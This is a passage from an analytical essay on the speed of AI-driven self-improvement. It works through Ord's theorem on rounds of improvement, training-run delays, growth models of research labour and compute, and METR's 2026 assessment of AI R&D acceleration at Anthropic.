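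Those models use a differential equation, d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, in which *A* is the AI's capability, *k* is a constant, and *r* measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If *r* is above 1, capability reaches infinity in a finite time. With *r* = 2, *k* = 1 and a starting level of 1, as in the most explosive version of Bostrom's formula, it does so after one year. But the equation lets every tiny improvement speed up the next one immediately. Ord replaces it with a difference equation, which moves in steps:

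*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + *f*(*A*ₙ)

Here *n* is the number of completed rounds, and *f*(*A*) is the improvement that a system of capability *A* can make in one round. Suppose that *f*(*A*) = *A*² and each round takes a year. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth year. This growth is faster than any exponential, but capability is finite at every date because only a finite number of rounds has happened and each has added a finite amount. Capability also stays finite for any other *f*, and when rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

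The rounds must therefore keep getting shorter for capability to become infinite. Under Ord's theorem, capability reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if *A*ₙ grows without bound and the sum *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + ... is finite, where *T*ₙ is the length of the *n*th round. If the sum is infinite, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and they can't add up to infinite capability. If the sum is finite, all the rounds fit within a finite time, and capability passes every level by then because *A*ₙ grows without bound.

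Rounds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of a year add up to one year. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, and their sum has no limit. (It grows very gradually. The first million rounds take just over fourteen years.)

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other, as two of Ord's examples show. If the *n*th round lasts 1/*n* and multiplies capability by 2^*A*, capability never reaches infinity. It does reach infinity if the *n*th round lasts 1/*n*^1.01, which is slightly less, and only adds 1/*n* to capability.

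Whether a process ever reaches infinity may matter little in practice. If both examples start from a capability of 1, the first four rounds take slightly over two years in each. By then, the process that never reaches infinity has a capability with 620 digits, while the one that does is at about 3. The second process takes fifty years to reach about 70 and a century to reach infinity. So we can use the theorem to tell which processes end in infinity, but not which would be more dangerous over the next few years.

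### Solomonoff's example, with and without a shortest round

The best-known example of an explosion driven by ever-shorter rounds of improvement goes back to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. In Ord's simplified version, which meets both conditions of the theorem, AI systems take over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI systems run on these computers, so they then think twice as fast. The next doubling therefore takes one year, and the one after that takes half a year. Infinitely many doublings happen within 2 + 1 + 1/2 + ... = 4 years.

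Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that it would halve every two once the artificial research community was as large as the human one. In the resulting equations, growth became infinite after a time that depended on spending. If a year's budget could buy, at the starting price, computing power equivalent to the entire human community of computer scientists, this took 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it took 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. Solomonoff read the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and expected growth of at least a hundredfold in the eleven-year case.

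In those equations, new computing power is available for research as soon as someone pays for it, with no wait for a chip factory. Ord's version has explicit rounds, but they shrink without limit, and real ones won't. If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four doublings still take 3.75 years in total, and each later one takes three months. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and fifteen months later they are a thousand times as fast. A minimum round length therefore keeps their speed from becoming infinite, but from the fourth doubling on, they still become sixteen times as fast every year.

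### Ord's phases

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. He expects each kind of loop to run into some step that takes a minimum amount of time. If each round also improves capability by a constant percentage, an explosion would pass through four phases, which he numbers 0 to 3.

In phase 0, people do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. In phase 1, AI does more and more of the research, the generation time falls towards machine speed, and the growth rate rises. Phase 2 begins when the generation time can fall no further. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than in phase 0. In phase 3, growth slows and capability levels off. The training data, the type of chip or algorithm, or some weakness in the AI that began the process could keep that level below the highest possible intelligence.

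The slow prologue corresponds to phase 0 and perhaps the beginning of phase 1. Phase 2 could be less dramatic than it sounds, because its speed depends on how much each round improves capability as well as on how long each round takes. Forethought's report on automation estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, or growing fourfold a year. If the shortest possible round is three months and each round doubles capability, phase 2 brings four doublings a year, only twice the earlier rate. If each three-month round instead brings a tenfold improvement, capability grows 10,000-fold a year.

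### What a company or regulator could measure

The conditions in Ord's theorem concern the whole endless series of rounds. He concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equations, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. For example, suppose a measure of capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the standard model with a single exponent, a growth rate that rises with capability implies that capability becomes infinite in a finite time. But if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, capability never becomes infinite, though it would still be about 310 times its starting level after a year.

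Falling doubling times don't show that rounds of self-improvement are getting shorter, because doubling time depends on both how long a round takes and how much it achieves. A loop that doubles its input in one second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two seconds. If each round achieves much more than the last, the doubling time can fall towards zero while the rounds stay the same length. In that case, capability can't reach infinity in a finite time.

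The choice of measure can also mislead. One common measure, estimated by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete reliably. Ord points out that this length could in theory become infinite once the AI stops making mistakes on a fairly narrow range of computer work, even though it might still be poor at learning new things. An apparent explosion in task length could therefore correspond to a rise to 100% in the AI's success rate on that work.

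Ord thinks measurements are still of some use. If doubling capability more than doubles the rate of progress over some range, that is evidence for an explosion, while a smaller increase is evidence against one. But the evidence is weak near the borderline, where small differences change the outcome and existing measures of capability are noisy. He recommends also looking at whether these returns are rising or falling, and at how quickly and how far the generation time can fall. Governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training on problems whose answers a computer can check. These figures would usefully add to those that Chan and colleagues want companies to report, none of which shows how long a generation takes.

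Outsiders have little evidence of the generation time besides public release dates, which have come closer together. Davidson's note put the gap between leading models at one to two years. Todd recounts in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that in 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and the more powerful Mythos two months later. But a company can release several models from one pretraining run, so the gap between releases can be much shorter than the generation time. Even investigators with inside access can share only part of what they learn. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

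Ord also warns that AI progress could be dangerous even without an explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of human-paced progress every year. Safety research, company decisions and public understanding would have to keep up, and Ord thinks this speed would bring many of the same dangers. The tenfold factor applies to progress as a whole, which is much more than a tenfold increase in researchers' labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI may already multiply the labour of Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, while the company's models improve only about twice as fast as before.

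### Ways round the delay

Developers can improve a model without retraining it by giving it better prompts, tools or scaffolds, or by storing its weights less precisely so that it is cheaper to run. According to Forethought's report on automation, a single technique applied after pretraining often improves a model in a particular domain as much as using five times the training computation would, and occasionally as much as using a hundred times would. Davidson left such gains out of the version of his takeoff model that includes retraining, and he concedes that they might allow a very fast takeoff.

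That would require a long series of such techniques. Two fivefold gains combine into a twenty-five-fold gain, which would be a serious jump if both applied to research in general, but most apply to particular kinds of task. Ord's argument about the scaffold is also a reason to doubt that the series could be endless. These techniques draw out or extend what a model can already do, so they could plausibly produce a burst of progress between training runs. It is much harder to see how they could take a system from human level to far beyond it without a new model.

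Shorter training runs are a more promising way to keep the loop accelerating. In Eth and Davidson's example, training becomes thirty times as efficient. Developers could then cut a two-month run to a third of its length, about twenty days, and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. They argue that as long as each run is somewhat shorter than the last, the length could eventually approach zero. But every cut uses up efficiency that could have made the model better. Cutting a 100-day run to one day takes a hundredfold gain, or between six and seven doublings. That would take more than three years at one doubling every six months, or about seven months at one a month.

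Companies also have a commercial reason to shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, because a run that lasts too long loses to one that starts later with better chips and algorithms. *The Longest Training Run*, by the research group Epoch AI, calculates from this trade-off that the best length is probably under three months if developers can't upgrade their hardware partway through. Runs had been getting longer, but Epoch AI later estimated that this would probably stop by around 2027.

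In a simplified case where only software improves and a training run has to keep the software it started with, the best length for a run is the software's doubling time divided by the natural logarithm of 2. The forum calculation about training time used the same rule to decide when to buy a computer. If software doubles every six months, the best run lasts almost nine months, which falls to about six weeks if software doubles every month. Companies would therefore shorten their runs even if they weren't planning for an explosion, as long as progress accelerated gradually enough for them to notice. This favours Davidson's smaller estimate of the delay, at least for a gradual build-up.

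A separate question is whether AI itself can make training much faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes a 2026 test on a "speedrun", a contest to train a small model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, and that most of the time went into ideas that failed. At that rate, doubling the speed would take seventy such gains, or about 1,100 hours, though later gains would surely take longer because the easy ideas get used first. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each per attempt to improve an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions. Because the test used AI models from mid-2026 and a small training run, it is weak evidence about later systems and large runs. The results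 could overstate as well as understate what AI can do, because METR (2026) also cautions that agents may do well on "textbook" problems without being able to improve the best algorithms at leading companies.

Research can also continue while a new model trains. This overlap shortens the gap between models, but not the generation time, which is how long it takes for one model's discoveries to produce a finished successor. Suppose that a batch of research takes three months and a training run takes another three. A company gets a new model every six months if it does them in turn, and every three months if it does both at once. But when a model is finished, the next training run is already starting, with methods that the previous model found. The new model's own discoveries go into the run after that, which ends six months after the new model was ready, so the generation time is still six months.

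Ord models this case with an equation in which the rate of progress depends on the capability the AI had one generation time earlier. Growth can then be smooth and faster than exponential, but with a fixed delay it can't reach infinity in finite time. The extra research done during training does speed up progress, so Davidson is right that ignoring it overstates the slowdown, but it can't replace shorter training runs.

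Finally, developers need not start from scratch each time. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Longest Training Run* argues that when runs last for months, companies have strong incentives to reuse models they have already trained. Davidson's toy model already assumes something like this, since new training adds to the original 100 days. Its 16 months are therefore not the time needed to retrain from scratch in every round, although the note's title implies that they are. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil has built a version that does start from scratch. Reuse works best when the new design resembles the old one. A radically different design usually can't reuse the old weights, so the largest improvements are also the most likely to need a full run.

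Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably "delay [a software intelligence explosion] rather than prevent it", but they accept that all the workarounds might fail. Ord would agree about the delay but expects training times to stop shrinking at some finite length, after which growth can't keep accelerating towards infinity. The two views differ little over the first year or two after AI takes over the research, when training runs can still get much shorter. By late 2026, the wait for new models was not visibly holding research back. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the following year.

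## Whether research gains outrun harder problems and scarce computing power

Even if each training run is short, the self-improvement loop can slow down, because research usually gets harder as a field uses up its easier ideas. Premise 4, that the loop runs fast once AI is competent at AI research, therefore holds only if the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of their work and those researchers have enough chips for their experiments.

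### A race between labour and difficulty

Most recent models of this race start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology. As Ord sets it out,

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

For AI research, *A* is the efficiency of AI software, or how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing power, and d*A*/d*t* is the rate at which *A* improves. *L* is the amount of research labour, and *δ* is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If *λ* is 0.5, four times as many researchers working at once get only twice as much done. The exponent *β*, which is above zero, accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, so with a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate falls as software improves.

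Once AI does the research, better software also means more researchers, because the same chips can run more copies. If the computing power for running them is fixed at *C*, then *L* = *CA*, and the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

Dividing by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, *δC*^*λ* *A*^(*λ*−*β*). This rate rises as software improves if *λ* is greater than *β*, and falls if *β* is greater. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long as the one before.

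A made-up example from Forethought's report on automation, by Eth and Davidson, covers both cases. One AI writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and the tenth takes more than six years. If each doubling needs only one and a half times as many, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and later ones keep getting shorter, so infinitely many fit into eight months. Two AIs write papers twice as fast as one, so *λ* is 1 in both cases, while *β* is about 1.58 in the first and 0.58 in the second.

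Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Hanson's 1998 objection that researchers make the big, easy improvements first therefore succeeds only if the difficulty grows faster than the labour that better software makes available.

Ord points out that the equation describes an explosion of efficiency or labour, not of intelligence. Better software gives the company more AI researchers but does not make them cleverer. A real company could also use its researchers to make a more intelligent system, so Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound.

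The papers that use this model define *r* differently. Ord's *r* is the whole exponent on *A*, 1 + *λ* − *β*. In Forethought's report, *r* is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles, which corresponds to *λ*/*β*. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses *λα*/*β*, where *α* is the weight of labour in research, as opposed to computing power for experiments. On each definition, growth accelerates when *r* is above 1. If *λ* is 0.6, *β* is 0.5 and *α* is 0.7, the three values are 1.1, 1.2 and 0.84. Only Davidson and Houlden's value is below 1, because only their definition allows for a fixed supply of computing power for experiments.

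### What past software progress suggests

Eth and Davidson estimate their *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort has grown. Their most relevant figure comes from Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition between 2012 and 2022, when training efficiency doubled about every nine months. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of people publishing on both computer vision and deep learning. Its median estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4.

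Epoch AI's central estimates of *r* for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of game-playing systems, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson also make a rough estimate of about 4 for algorithms in general, because the median algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. They advise particular caution with this figure because it uses graduates and programmers as a stand-in for research effort.

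Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates for what these data leave out. Better scaffolds and fine-tuning multiply the gains from better training, which could raise *r* by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which efficiency figures don't fully capture, could plausibly double it again. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. But the data come from years when computing power was growing fast, so researchers could run more experiments each year and pick the easy improvements at each new scale. For an explosion on fixed hardware, they therefore lower the range to between 0.5 and 2. They put the probability of such an explosion at 30% to 60% if people don't step in to slow it down.

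The adjustments are judgements, and they are larger than the gap between the measured 1.4 and the dividing line at 1. The final range runs from 0.5 to 2, so it gives hardly any reason to expect software research to explode rather than fizzle out, but it does count against being confident in either outcome.

Premise 4 could still hold in a fizzle if "fast" does not have to mean "ever faster". Suppose the first doubling after automation takes a month. With *r* at 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly comparable to the yearly growth in leading AI systems' capacity from software and hardware combined, but it would start from systems that can already do all AI research. With *r* at 3, the next doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and software in the model reaches infinity in less than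 three months.

The length of the prologue may affect *r*, which must fall to zero as software approaches the best that a given set of chips can run. Eth and Davidson infer that the sooner AI takes over the research, the more likely it is that *r* will still be above 1. A long prologue would use up more of the easy software improvements before the loop began, making an explosion from software alone less likely, even if it also left a larger hardware overhang.

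Eth and Davidson think software can still improve a lot. They estimate that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations as the person grows up, while training the most powerful AI systems of early 2025 took close to 10^26. If the brain estimate is about right, training could become a hundred times as efficient before it matched human learning, and there is no particular reason to think human learning is the limit.

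### How much progress could fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden simulate what would happen after a company had automated all its AI research. They assume that it can replace each human researcher with thirty equally able AIs, each thinking thirty times as fast as a person, and that its computing power stays fixed from then on. They ran the simulation many times with different values for three quantities:

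- Automation at first makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- Their *r* starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and falls steadily as software improves.
- Software can become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before it reaches its limits.

The results give these probabilities:

| Progress, measured at recent rates | Within a year | Within four months |
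|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years is about the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden don't expect thirty years' worth of progress in one year unless AI research moves to a radically new approach. They estimate that their model implies about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*. They say they put little faith in the specific numbers, and that how far software can improve before reaching its limits is especially uncertain.

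Most of the speed in the median case comes from the initial jump and very little from later acceleration. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has accounted for half of recent AI progress. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed there, a year would bring eight years' worth of software progress, or four years' worth of AI progress overall, which is already more than three years' worth. Acceleration after the jump would be slight. Thirty AIs at thirty times human speed provide 900 times as much labour, but the median gain in speed is only eightfold, which implies that progress rises with roughly the 0.3 power of labour. If that relationship held and *r* stayed at 1.2, each doubling would take only about 3.5% less time than the one before.

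The slow-prologue argument depends heavily on when the eightfold gain arrives. If premise 2 is right, nearly all of it comes at once, when AI becomes competent. If AI speeds up research gradually, as Christiano expects, much of the gain comes during the build-up and the final step is smaller. Davidson and Houlden also simulated a gradual build-up, and their broad conclusion about how much progress fits into a year still held.

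### When AI researchers have to wait for chips

Newman objects that AI researchers would have too few chips to test their ideas. This objection applies to any software explosion, and its strength depends on how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that wants to do the same amount of research at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of computing power to labour by *σ*%. The inputs are substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If *σ* is zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra computing power.

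The table shows how much more effective research becomes as labour grows while computing power for experiments stays fixed. It uses a standard formula with constant *σ* and gives both inputs equal weight.

| Labour grows | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 2-fold | 32-fold | 266-fold |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2-fold | 1,000-fold | about 250,000-fold |

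With *σ* at 0.5, more labour can at most double the research effort. This limit depends on the weight of computing power, and would be tenfold if that weight were a tenth. So even if labour and computing power are strong complements, there could be a large one-off gain when AI takes over the research, but the gain couldn't keep growing.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows how the condition for a software explosion in the growth model depends on *σ*. If *σ* is above 1, *λ* must exceed *β*, as in the simple version. If *σ* is exactly 1, as Davidson and Houlden assume, *λα* must exceed *β*. If *σ* is below 1, *β* must be negative, which means that each proportional improvement makes the next one easier to find. A fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

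To estimate *σ*, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each of the 27 observations covers one company in one year and includes staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the computing power used in training. If companies use much more computing power per employee when it gets cheaper, that suggests it can replace labour.

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* in two ways. In the baseline specification, research depends on labour and the total amount of computing power for research. This gave a *σ* of 2.58, which implies that a shortage of chips would not stop a software explosion. The other specification replaces total computing power with the number of experiments the company can run at close to the size of its largest models. This gave −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is close to zero,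 AI researchers would achieve almost nothing extra without more experiments.

The estimates conflict because a unit of computation became much cheaper relative to wages, while an experiment at the scale of the largest models became more expensive. In both specifications, the companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing power. That growing share suggests that computing power can replace labour if its price is measured per unit of computation, but that companies can't manage without it if the price is measured per large experiment.

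Neither estimate is reliable enough to decide the matter. Whitfill and Wu lacked yearly figures for research computing, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company and year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of the computing power for research and development and final training runs took 10%. An error in the ratio would matter little if it were equally wrong for every company and year. But assuming a constant ratio also means assuming that the number of large experiments a company can run never changes, and Whitfill and Wu admit that their second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

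The baseline also has problems. If it were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models would not have changed the estimate, but it clearly did. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, the baseline estimate fell to 0.89. They describe the results of this check as qualitatively similar, but by their own conditions, an estimate of 0.89 makes a software explosion implausible.

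### Can AI learn more from smaller experiments?

Eth and Davidson respond to the objection about scarce computing power by arguing that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If researchers could train a system like GPT-3 on a laptop, each of them could run experiments of that size. This reply works if experiments can stay the same size, but not if useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. An AI company will use the same efficiency gains to make those models more capable, so an experiment close to the frontier will take as large a share of its chips as before.

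They also suggest that researchers could run small experiments and predict the results at full size. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Whitfill and Wu's second specification already allows for this. If a company can learn from experiments a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many useful experiments, but a fixed factor doesn't change whether growth can accelerate. To change that, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

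Research gains might well outrun harder problems and scarce computing power for a while. Eth and Davidson list several ways in which plentiful labour could get more out of each experiment. AI researchers could find bugs before a run starts, choose more informative experiments, stop a run as soon as the result is clear, and analyse every result in depth. They could also work more on prompts and scaffolds, which need little computing power to test. Nobody has measured how much computing power these methods can save, and such a measurement would matter more to the compute objection than another estimate of *σ* from past spending.

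If these savings run out early, the company needs more computing power as well as competence at AI research to end the prologue, and the speed of the loop depends on how quickly it can get that computing power. Buying more chips may not help. In Whitfill and Wu's second specification, computing power for research matters relative to the computing power used to train the largest model, so a company that doubles both can run no more large experiments than before. To run more, it would have to stop making its models bigger for a time and use the new chips for research.

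### Growth in chips, money and research together

Davidson and Houlden keep computing power fixed to see what software could do by itself, as do Whitfill and Wu. In practice, companies are buying chips as fast as they can, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total computing power of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. More capable AI also earns money that pays for more chips.

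*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of research at once. Progress in one sector can help research in another, as when better software helps engineers design better chips. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as AI took over further tasks quickly enough.

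This counts against the idea that people must finish building the necessary hardware before a takeoff can start, because in the simulation the chips arrive during the takeoff and AI helps to pay for them. But six years is much longer than a hard takeoff, which would take months. As in Davidson's 2023 model, people might get several years of warning before an abrupt finish. The simulation also begins with software research already fully automated, so it doesn't estimate how long people need to automate it.

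Cunningham and colleagues ask instead how strong the feedback already is. They look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no further growth in staff or computing power. Their test multiplies three quantities, and the result has to be above 1:

- *The return to research.* Software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1.
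- *The effect of better software on capability.* Capability here means a model's score on an index that Epoch AI compiles. The score rises by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.
- *The effect of capability on research.* This is how much more productive research becomes when the score rises by one point.

The third figure is the least certain. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point, for the product to be above 1. Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that it has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The feedback is therefore about 60% as strong as it would have to be, though they think it has been getting stronger.

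A different estimate of software progress would reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting all kinds of software improvement. If research inputs still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research inputs may be growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding AIs had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in inputs lowers the estimated return to research, unless software progress has sped up to match. So the calculation is only weak evidence that the threshold still lay ahead in 2026.

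Two of the researchers who wrote the paper make much the same assessment in a note for METR (2026). They call the numbers a very loose first draft. They consider possible shortages of data, experiments, computing power for training AIs, and computing power for running them, any of which could make an acceleration fizzle out. They do not find overwhelming evidence for any of these shortages, and cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

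If the 9% figure is about right, AI research in 2026 still needed people and a growing supply of chips to keep accelerating, as one would expect on the slow-prologue view. But it was no longer human-paced, because an AI that adds 9% to research productivity with every point on the index contributes much more than premise 2 allows.

### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

In the 2026 essay *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that friction reduces how much each gain contributes to the next, and that this prevents a fast takeoff. According to METR's note, Lambert reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so he can deny that it is happening while agreeing that AI makes research much faster.

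The kind of work that AI does best partly supports this view. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, name Lambert among several people who say that AI can contribute to frontier research by itself, but picks only the low-hanging fruit. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could lead to a "growth spurt" that soon ends. As with Amdahl's law, if two processes each use half the resources in training and AI can improve only one, it can at most double the efficiency of the whole. Progress then slows again unless AI starts improving the other process. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making existing models run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing new architectures.

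The best reply to Lambert is that friction must keep getting worse to stop an acceleration. In Forethought's example of an explosion, each doubling needs one and a half times as many papers as the last, and the process reaches infinity in eight months. If 30% of every AI's work is wasted, each doubling takes longer but is still shorter than the one before, and the process reaches infinity in about eleven and a half months. In the growth model, a constant loss lowers *δ* and leaves *λ* and *β* unchanged.

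The result changes if the waste grows with the number of AIs. Suppose twice as many AIs produce only one and a half times as many useful papers. Their output then grows exactly as fast as the difficulty, so every doubling takes two months and growth stays exponential. With any more waste, growth slows.

Lambert's conclusion therefore holds only if losses rise as AI does more of the research. This could easily happen, since more AIs would duplicate more work, compete for the same chips and produce more results to check. But companies will also use AI to reduce these losses, and the estimate that feedback has been strengthening suggests that, so far, losses have not grown fast enough to cancel the gains.

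Even if Lambert is right about acceleration, a fast phase could still follow the prologue. Eth and Davidson's rough guess is that software efficiency would double every month or two once AI had automated the research. If friction then kept the doubling time constant, efficiency would grow between 64-fold and about 4,000-fold a year, compared with fourfold a year in early 2025.

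## What AI research up to late 2026 shows

Most of the data behind these growth models come from years when people did nearly all AI research. By the second half of 2026, AI was doing enough of the research that outsiders tried to measure its effect, and one group had spent weeks inside a leading company to do so.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), these staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised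 if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch AI index that Cunningham and colleagues used. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the figure drops to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Models are also approaching the maximum scores on the benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

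METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Hiring may be one of the other factors. A LessWrong user points out in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, one as the biggest factor.

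Readers can't check the 80% figure. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR concluded that it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop a further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up. That is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement for the two conclusions that matter most to the slow-prologue argument. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that member's work.

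The index is public, and people disagree about its shape. dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, then a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, and found that this also fits the data quite well. On this reading, progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models can argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the rate of progress never changed. The unreleased models rule out that argument. The distinction matters because ordinary research sometimes produces a jump, whereas a self-improvement loop should produce a lasting change in the slope.

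Even a lasting change in slope can have a cause other than a loop. Epoch AI had found acceleration in three of four measures of capability and traced it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The case for a loop therefore depends on METR's judgement about the causes, most of which Anthropic kept private.

Evidence also comes from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published the log-perplexity of thirteen models on a fixed sample from its own codebase. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. This is a far bigger change than the one in Anthropic's index, but the two scales are not comparable, and nobody has a reliable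 way to convert perplexity into research skill. Larger training runs or more code in the training data could also have steepened the fall. The figures confirm that something changed at OpenAI early in 2026 but don't identify the cause.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have more than doubled what researchers get done, because their labour is only one of several inputs to progress. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She estimates the uplift as follows.

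A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Since training compute grew no faster than before, software has to supply all the extra growth. If each used to contribute one unit of growth, then raising the total from two units to four requires three from software, so software has to improve three times as fast. Cotra puts this speedup at 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

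Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and can partly replace each other (an elasticity of substitution of 1), progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling progress then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The number of human researchers grows at about the old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this the uplift is about tenfold, as if every researcher had ten days for each calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold.

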